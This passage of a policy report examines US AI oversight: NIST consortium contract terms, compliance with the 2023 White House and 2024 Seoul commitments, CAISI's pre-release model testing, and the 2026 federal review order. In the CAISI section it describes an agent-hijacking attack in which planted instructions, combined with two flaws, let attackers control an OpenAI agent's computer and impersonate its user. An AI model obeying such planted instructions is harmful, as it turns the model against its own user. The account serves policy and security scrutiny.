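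Finally, NIST can amend the agreement, and a member that does not sign the amendment faces termination. Members can also leave on 30 days' notice. In its May 2026 notice, NIST said only that existing members "may be asked" to sign amendments, but in a press release the same day it said that they "must". An organisation that had joined in 2024 to work on trustworthy AI had no vote on the new terms and had to accept the new direction or lose its place.

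A member can leave with little expense or legal trouble. The loss of influence may matter more, because a former member can read the published results but can no longer help draft them. A single departure also puts little pressure on NIST, which would still have hundreds of members. The agency would have little reason to reconsider unless many members left together, or the few companies with the most advanced models did.

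### What members may say

The 2026 amendment also controls what members say in public. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July, allows members to announce on LinkedIn that they have joined, but only with one approved statement. The statement consists of a sentence saying that the member is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science, a disclaimer that NIST neither evaluates commercial products in the consortium nor endorses any, and a reference to the official notices. NIST adds that "any further public statements should not be made" and promises "appropriate action" against members who go beyond the text.

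Members may share information about NIST's AI work on social media if NIST has already published it. If they plan an outside article, such as an opinion piece, they must send the draft to the consortium's staff, who work with NIST's public affairs office to "review and clear" it. This rule presumably covers only articles about the consortium, though this is not explicit in the answer.

Some of this is understandable. Among hundreds of members, a few would surely be tempted to present membership as a government endorsement, and the disclaimer addresses that. But a ban on false claims of endorsement would have been enough. The actual rule would also cover a member who believed that a task group had dropped a useful test because companies disliked it. That member could use the approved statement, which does not mention the dispute, or ask NIST for permission to publish criticism of its consortium.

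An organisation's CRADA must name everyone who contributes, including people who only help with the research and never deal with NIST. New team members cannot start until an amendment is signed. This makes it clear who has access to shared material, but makes it harder for a member to bring in an outside expert for an afternoon.

### A hub that sets terms, or an ordinary research contract

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that most of these clauses solve problems that any large research group would have. Without a standard contract, 290 organisations would need almost 42,000 separate agreements to set terms with one another. The contract has to change for everyone at once, because members working under different versions could not easily share results. Somebody must also be able to end a dispute, or a few determined members could block the work.

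The form of the contract is not unusual either. NIST's founding notice cites a federal statute on cooperative research that also underlies MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement*, a model contract from a Defense Department research centre. That contract has blanks for only one partner's name. A partner in a two-party agreement probably has more room to bargain than a consortium member, because hundreds of others don't have to accept each change it requests. Recruitment by letter is also normal at NIST. In the same week as the renaming, the Federal Register (2026) carried a notice for another NIST consortium that was to start on 25 August and would also accept letters.

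There is also a case for giving NIST final authority. If the largest companies could outvote the agency, the consortium would be more exposed to regulatory capture, and its draft standards would be less credible to everyone else. NIST's authority offers some protection against that, but only while NIST wants to resist industry. Oduro doubts that it does, pointing out that CAISI now describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

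The critical reading is strongest on the consortium's aims. NIST justified the 2026 change by citing a 2020 law on AI research, a January 2025 executive order and the White House's AI Action Plan. It did not present the change as something members had requested. The October joining page adds that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". The original aims had also come from an executive order. Under both presidents, the government chose the aims and members helped with the methods.

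That leaves room for joint work inside the task groups. Engineers from a company, a university and NIST can share what they know about testing for biological risks and write a better method than any of them would have alone. The stricter standard also requires both sides to shape the aims and take part in decisions, and the contract guarantees very little of this. A manager could choose to run the consortium as a collaboration, but a successor could stop doing so without breaching the contract.

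The zero drafts may offer the best chance to find out which happens. If NIST publishes successive versions along with members' comments, outsiders could check whether the comments changed anything. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the consortium, and under the 2026 rules a member who wanted to write a frank account would first have to send the draft to NIST.

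## The 2023 White House commitments and how far they were kept

On 21 July 2023, four months before NIST set up its consortium, seven AI companies publicly promised the White House that they would follow eight practices. This arrangement was simpler than the consortium, with no contract and no one assigned to check on the companies. Researchers and journalists have since compared the promises with what the companies disclosed, which gives a rough count of what the signatories did.

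### Who signed and what they promised

The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

It isn't clear who proposed which clause. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), President Biden and the vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and the White House held a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. Officials also consulted 20 other governments about the commitments. The Associated Press wrote, in a report PBS News published as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the administration had "brokered" the safeguards.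 The companies may well have had some influence on the terms, since two of the eight commitments concern security, the subject of the meeting they had requested.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full July version. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both staff and outside experts, for risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and bias;
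2. share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it) against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or other means of recognising AI-generated sound and images;
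6. publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support public education about AI.

None of the eight commitments requires a company to delay a model that does badly in testing. The last one describes work that most of these companies would have wanted to do and advertise anyway.

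The July commitments were narrower in scope than the list suggests. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this explicit focus on the most powerful models notable. However, a company could release a model about as capable as GPT-4 without being expected to red-team it under the commitments. The wording also left unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each release, which matters because the frontier moves every few months.

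The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold for the September group to each company's own most advanced model. Under the earlier threshold, a company like Adobe, which makes creative software, might never have released a model that the commitments covered. Red-teaming and information sharing now also had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contracts, and a company had to examine a listed risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This last condition is sensible for an image generator, which is unlikely to help anyone carry out a cyberattack, but it leaves the company to judge what is relevant.

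The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered mostly the same issues. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023, but the next administration rescinded it and left the voluntary commitments in place.

### How the companies scored

A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy". *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but could not establish what the commitments had changed.

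In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did a much fuller check that covered all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt, and wrote a test for each. For example, they split red-teaming into three indicators: whether a company tests its models internally, whether it uses outside experts, and whether its tests cover every risk on the White House's list. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it passed the test, and 0 otherwise.

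The team collected documents up to the end of 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed their disagreements. The two agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Since about half of the final scores were 1s, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so a fair amount of the scoring depended on judgement.

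The mean score was 53.3% and the median 50.0%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI and Anthropic differ by a single scoring judgement.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' existing business practices fitted the commitments better. The July companies also had slightly longer to publish evidence, though both groups had more than 15 months. Inflection was an exception, signing in July but scoring 36.7%, below the September average. The other six July signatories were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and they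 averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for all the other companies. There are too few companies to separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the Forum or being a leading developer.

The commitments themselves differed even more than the companies did.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 92% | 14 | 1 |
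| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 1 (by default) | 10 |

The score for watermarks is inflated because Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to the half of the companies that had no flagship model producing sound or images. The other eight averaged 83.9%, which is still higher than for any other commitment. Apple, one of those eight, scored zero.

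Wang and colleagues give two averages for weight security, the lowest-scoring commitment: 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The averages differ because the first counts Palantir as zero. The second gives it full marks by default since, as far as the team knew, it does not train frontier models. Such defaults can raise a company's score considerably. In the detailed scores, Palantir has 14 points out of 30, or 47%, but seven of those points are defaults. It scored 30% on the 23 indicators that applied to it.

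### One indicator in detail

The companies had promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on safety risks. To pass the indicator for sharing information with government, a company had to share non-public information through a sustained arrangement whose main purpose was safety. The information had to concern risks, the capabilities of the company's systems or attempts to get around safeguards.

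Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, giving an average of 12.5%. Both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine new models before and after release. Microsoft and Meta supplied services to the federal government, but they had published nothing showing that those contracts involved sharing safety information. Stability AI had taken part in a Senate forum on AI, but this did not count because the company had not initiated the forum and the exchange was not ongoing.

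All 16 companies belonged to the NIST consortium, so Wang and colleagues gave each a point on the indicator for joining a forum on safety standards, which was one part of the commitment. They did not count membership as sharing information with government, the other part, which had a separate indicator, because they found no sign that companies gave NIST non-public information on risks through the consortium.

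Microsoft's zero means the team found no public evidence of a suitable arrangement. Microsoft could have briefed officials in private, and this commitment did not require it to tell the public. OpenAI's point shows that a government institute had access to its models, but not what the institute found or whether OpenAI acted on the findings.

The point also does not show that the pledge led to the agreement. The institute did not exist in July 2023, and OpenAI might have wanted its help even without the pledge. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories only once and did not score non-signatories.

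The same limits apply throughout the study. A company may not disclose how it protects its model weights because the details would help a thief, so the low score for weight security may reflect secrecy more than carelessness. Still, at least one company met each of the three security indicators with public evidence, so some disclosure is possible. Anthropic, for instance, mentioned an insider-risk programme in its published safety policy.

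In other places the team scored generously, giving companies credit for positive steps even when their other conduct conflicted with them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

Companies judged themselves by looser standards than the rubric's. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but on that reading the commitment would be the same as the one on public reporting. Salesforce cited a programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as success, fit each company's role, and require a public report after a set period, such as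 six months. They praise Anthropic for keeping a page that lists what it has done on each commitment.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises to the British and South Korean governments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The others included xAI, the French company Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats the White House's eight practices in its preamble, then sets out what a company should do if a model proves dangerous.

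Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If the company could not keep risks below the thresholds, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent. Its testers find that a new model can do this, and its engineers add filters to block such requests. If the testers can still get around the filters, the company must fix the problem or withhold the model. Under the White House commitments, a company would have had to look for the danger and report its findings, but could then have released the model.

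The weak point is that each company sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from its home government "as appropriate", but the government does not make the decision. This is nearly the reverse of the NIST consortium, where the agency has the final say. A company could set a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it, or describe the danger so vaguely that nobody can tell when a model has become too risky. The signatories did accept that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. They could withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, but they were still expected to share those details with trusted parties such as governments.

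Some companies had to do little to meet the deadline. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which the company prepared for the French summit, cites a framework it had published in December 2023, five months before Seoul. On 7 February 2025, days before the French summit, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the coding company Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai had also signed, bringing the total to 20.

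Ten months after the deadline, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies that had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Ten of them had signed in Seoul. The other six of the 16 original signatories were not on the list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The two Chinese companies that joined in February 2025 were also missing. The count does not distinguish strict frameworks from weak ones.

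Companies can also change a framework after publishing it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news organisation Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

It is debatable whether this broke the Seoul commitments. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. But they also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot control, with no exception for companies with close rivals. Wang and colleagues had given Anthropic full marks for red-teaming and public reporting, neither of which required it to stop work while others continued.

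### Better practice or convenient promises

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the pledges as a "bridge to government action", and their defenders don't usually claim that they were enough on their own. On this view, companies try different methods, the better ones spread, and legislators later have tested methods to put into law.

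Some evidence is consistent with voluntary commitments having influenced companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they promised to create or join a body for sharing safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The number of companies with safety frameworks also grew from a few in late 2023 to 12 by the end of 2025, and the public deadline set at the 2024 Seoul summit gave slower companies a reason to finish theirs. But some leading developers had adopted frameworks before the summit, and may have persuaded others by example.

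The claim that the commitments prepared the way for law is harder to support in the United States. At the federal level, they led to an executive order that the next president revoked. Binding rules came from the European Union and from states such as California, and a company's score on the White House commitments does not measure whether its pledge helped to shape those rules.

The critics argue that companies kept the promises that already suited them. Harris (2024), a witness before the Senate Judiciary Committee, called the White House commitments positive steps, "but not enough". He warned that a company acting responsibly on its own may lose out to one that does not. In his example, Facebook reduced the number of viral videos on its platforms in 2018, TikTok filled the gap, and Facebook later brought such videos back to compete. Anthropic's new condition about competitors reflects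 the same pressure.

The commitment on public reporting is the best test of this criticism, because it is the only one in which the companies promised to publish. Failing to disclose something is therefore much closer to breaking a promise under this commitment than under the others. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 listed uses they considered inappropriate. Only five published safety evaluations that covered severe dangers, and only five gave the results of adversarial testing. Companies have commercial reasons to advertise their models' abilities and legal reasons to forbid misuse, but much less reason to publicise a dangerous flaw.

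Even this comparison is imperfect. Microsoft and Nvidia published some safety results but failed the first criterion because the results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It would be unreasonable to expect tests for those risks from Adobe, whose flagship model generates images.

Other scores fit the criticism less well. Companies have an obvious interest in protecting their model weights and in hearing about security flaws before criminals do, yet these were the two lowest-scoring commitments. Secrecy probably explains part of the low score for protecting weights, but not the one for reporting flaws, because a reward programme attracts few reports unless people know about it. Some companies may not have considered outside reports worth the effort, and others had little to offer rewards for because they mostly use models that somebody else built.

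The scores therefore support a limited version of the criticism. Companies were much more willing to publish material that helped them sell or defend a product than evidence that it might be dangerous, but self-interest does not explain every gap. The defenders' claim that the pledges changed behaviour is unproven, though it is most plausible for the companies that wrote their first safety framework after the Seoul summit.

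OpenAI, the signatory that scored highest, has since written that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and wants Congress to pass mandatory national requirements. The company may sincerely believe the risks call for a law, but a law would also serve its interests by binding competitors that have promised nothing.

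## US government testing of unreleased models

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only White House signatories that could show publicly that they regularly shared safety information with the US government. They shared it through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the testing centre within NIST that became CAISI in June 2025. The centre's staff test individual companies' models, often before public release, so they may learn things that bear directly on a release, but they cannot stop it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, nobody at the companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to them.

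### The agreements

The institute signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the two companies in August 2024. NIST announced that the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also research how to test for risks and reduce them, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the White House's AI Action Plan and directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

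By then the centre had a different mission. In 2024 NIST had presented the agreements as a way to advance safe and trustworthy AI. A year later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) said CAISI's task was to work with developers to protect the private sector from security risks such as hackers. The May 2026 announcement dealt mainly with national security and international competition. Much of the testing could continue, since a model that can help with a cyberattack is a concern under either mission. But as with the consortium, all the reasons NIST gave for the new terms came from the government.

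The NIST consortium's contract is public, but NIST does not appear to have published these agreements. Outsiders therefore don't know how long before release a company must hand over a model, whether it may withhold one, or what happens if the centre finds a serious problem. NIST said the new agreements were flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, which may mean the two sides settle such matters case by case. That could make the work more collaborative than a fixed contract would, or it could let a company decide each time how much to share.

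### How an evaluation runs

Two early tests give the best public view of the process. In autumn 2024 the US institute and its British counterpart examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls this a joint evaluation, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests". They tested the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development. The American team also tested its safeguards and used a language model to grade the answers, according to the institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published results four weeks after it, leaving out the British results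 on biology.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) evaluated OpenAI's o1 model in a similar way, covering biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. They specified that they had tested "a version of" o1. A company may keep adjusting a model until release, so the results may not apply exactly to the version that customers get.

NIST says that developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. This matters because a model that refuses to answer a question about nerve agents may still be able to answer it. Suppose the public version of a model refuses 98 of 100 such questions, while a version without safeguards answers 70 correctly. The first figure shows how well the safeguards handle plain requests. The second shows how much someone could learn by getting around the safeguards or stealing the model, which a tester with only the public version would not see.

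Evaluators from other parts of government may take part. CAISI convenes them in the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security who regularly give feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where a government weapons scientist could check a model's answer against secret knowledge. But the company's own engineers may lack the clearance to learn exactly what their model got right.

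It is less clear who may publish the results. The two institutes published their own reports in 2024. But when CAISI found security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025, NIST issued only a short notice that referred readers to the companies' own blogs for details. Since June 2026 the White House has stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. None of this shows whether a company could veto a report that CAISI wanted to publish.

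Testing methods are still immature, particularly for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each one. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the example of booking a flight in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake along the way. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave, even in cases this simple.

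### More than 40 evaluations

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that were still unreleased. This rate suggests that companies kept cooperating after the change of president, and their own accounts of tests in 2025 support this.

NIST gave the total just after a sentence that mentioned testing before release, assessment after release and "other research", so it is unclear how many of the evaluations happened early enough to affect a release. NIST also didn't explain whether testing one model in both biology and cybersecurity counts as one evaluation or two. CAISI has also assessed Chinese models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. It is unclear whether the total includes these assessments, which require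 no agreement with a developer.

The share of major American models that CAISI tested before release would be more useful than the number of evaluations, because forty evaluations could cover nearly all of those models or only a minority. It would also help to know how many tests found a serious problem and how many of those problems the companies then fixed.

### What the findings changed

CAISI's findings are known to have changed a product most clearly in the case of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer and visit websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team had early access, which helped them understand how the system worked, and later attacked the released version.

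CAISI's testers found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it obeys the attacker instead of its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

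This account comes from OpenAI, which had reason to present the partnership favorably, but the details are specific and somewhat embarrassing, and NIST endorsed the account in its notice. The work also looks more like collaboration than fulfilling a contract. OpenAI describes it as an effort to learn how outside evaluators could help find and fix flaws in such systems, and each side shared information the other lacked.

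The case is weaker evidence for testing before release. The team attacked a product already on the market, so customers had been exposed to the flaws for some time, and early access had not prevented that. The fix was also quick and clearly in OpenAI's interest.

A little more evidence comes from before a release, when CAISI and the British institute each tested several versions of the filters Anthropic planned to use with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits their findings with helping to strengthen the company's defences. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to CAISI, because both institutes were involved.

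Neither case delayed a release. In June 2026, however, the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, on national-security grounds. NDTV reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later, saying that the company had addressed the government's concerns. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and the centre's director reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence, and that the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. It says CAISI played an equally marginal part in the government's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

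Transformer also compared the two companies' safety documents for these models. The documents list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out or the government classified. Even so, there is no public case of a CAISI finding holding back a model.

### Two directors in three months

The agreements rely on the government being a stable partner, which it was not in 2026. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director and lost the post four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had held several government science posts.

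In May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, although a press-release service kept a copy. The department gave no reason. The most detailed explanation is in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times that draws largely on unnamed sources. The sources said that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on testing advanced models. Removing the announcement did not cancel the agreements, and there is no report that any of the three ended.

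The same sources said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. Cairncross had pushed for security to play a larger part in testing. Some of his colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI continued to test models and advise other agencies in private.

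Fall resigned in July, three months after taking the job. The administration did not explain his departure, but a Commerce official described his appointment as temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while looking for a permanent one. In the same month, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme that coordinates reports of security flaws across federal agencies, but did not name CAISI as a participant.

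By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change presumably followed from a September order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes the order in connection with a similar change at the Pentagon.

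On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. There they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A month later two unnamed former officials told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports may describe the same change. According to AP, the centre still had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research.

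CAISI was short of money throughout. It received $10 million in each financial year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AP puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer writes that the British institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI. The estimates differ because Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, which brings CAISI's funds for the year to about $15 million. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

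### Politicisation or promotion

Critics fear that the White House could suppress or soften findings that are inconvenient for technology companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. In his view, this pushes aside other risks, including to privacy and civil rights, and leaves decisions of great public importance unexplained.

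If officials removed Burns as director because of where he used to work, they might also use test results against a company they dislike. A company that agreed in 2024 to show its unreleased models to scientists at a civilian agency may not have expected political staff to be so closely involved. It could presumably end the agreement, but a developer that stops cooperating with the White House may be treated worse in its other dealings with the government.

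Others think the centre could gain from being closer to the president, because it might get more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. The Information also cited a senior Commerce official who said that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If that is right, the White House did not simply seize control. However, both of the officials cited had an interest in making the change look orderly.

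The Fable and Mythos decision gives the hopeful reading some support. CAISI's experts had tested the model but still had little say, so a position closer to the president could give their work more influence. Kratsios, one of the two men the three officials would report to, had also told Congress in July that the centre needed more resources. But in November, AP still reported its budget as $10 million.

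The two readings can both be true, since the centre's staff may become more influential inside government while outsiders learn less about what they find. So far there is better evidence that outsiders are learning less. In June the White House told the centre to pause publication while the government carried out the executive order, but the centre was still not publishing five months later. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but an alteration would be hard to detect without published reports.

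Congress has not been able to fill the gap. According to AP, members began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) does not name CAISI, but the centre is part of the department.

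### Why developers want to keep the centre

OpenAI lobbied for CAISI while the White House was restricting it. Sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI and other companies had spoken to officials about preserving the centre's power. OpenAI also argued publicly, in a policy blueprint in June, that the centre should have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies.

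OpenAI had practical reasons to want government testing. CAISI's experts had found a way to hijack one of OpenAI's products, and few outside firms can combine security research with knowledge from the rest of government. A company can also tell customers that a public body has examined its model.

Security agencies are the likely alternative to CAISI for testing, and they might share less with companies and be quicker to delay a release. Analysts told the *Journal* that this prospect could change how companies plan their launches. The restrictions on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 had already shown how unpredictable the government could be. Five senators called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Companies must have found CAISI, a small technical centre with no power to block releases, attractive by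 comparison.

That last point is the main reason to suspect regulatory capture. CAISI depends on the companies for access to their models, and Lutnick made it industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI also recruits from companies whose models it tests. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, once led alignment research at OpenAI. Kratsios wants to hire experts for "tours of duty", since many could earn far more in private companies. But someone who expects to return to a developer may hesitate to offend it.

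Still, a testing centre needs people who understand advanced models, and most such people have worked for a developer. CAISI also kept attacking ChatGPT Agent after its first results suggested that the flaws were harmless, as a good tester should. The companies did not control the centre in 2026, because the White House halted its reports against the wishes of at least one of them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, had warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow deployment, and OpenAI was asking for more government testing than he seemed to want.

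The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have also promoted independent evaluation firms, whose access the companies can limit and whose services they can drop. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology group, asked AP what role government testing would then have. One answer is that a public body can have both secret knowledge and financial independence from the companies, provided it has its own funding.

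In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year. He thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. Legal status would make it harder for a president to abolish or sideline the centre, but would not oblige companies to act on its findings. A more ambitious draft bill would have CAISI license and oversee independent auditors. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

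OpenAI's support for CAISI would be stronger evidence of a shared interest in safety if the company also supported letting CAISI delay a release. Both sides benefit when testers find a flaw that engineers can fix in a day. Their interests are more likely to diverge when a model has a dangerous ability that would take months to remove and a competitor is about to launch its own model. If CAISI and a developer have ever faced that situation, neither has said publicly how they resolved it.

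## The 30-day federal review of frontier models

CAISI had tested unreleased models since 2024 under agreements with individual companies. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second kind of review, led by the security agencies, in which a developer can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days. Taking part is voluntary, but a company may not feel free to refuse because the government also buys AI systems, controls their export and prosecutes computer crime.

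### What the order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three departments 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The order gave NIST only a consultative role.

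The departments first had to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model". In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray finds it notable that an intelligence agency makes this decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning where the threshold lies.

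The departments also had to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.

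The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, although news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. If a company plans to give its partners a model on 1 July, the government could have it from 1 June. If the partners then need a month to repair their systems, the public will get the model in August.

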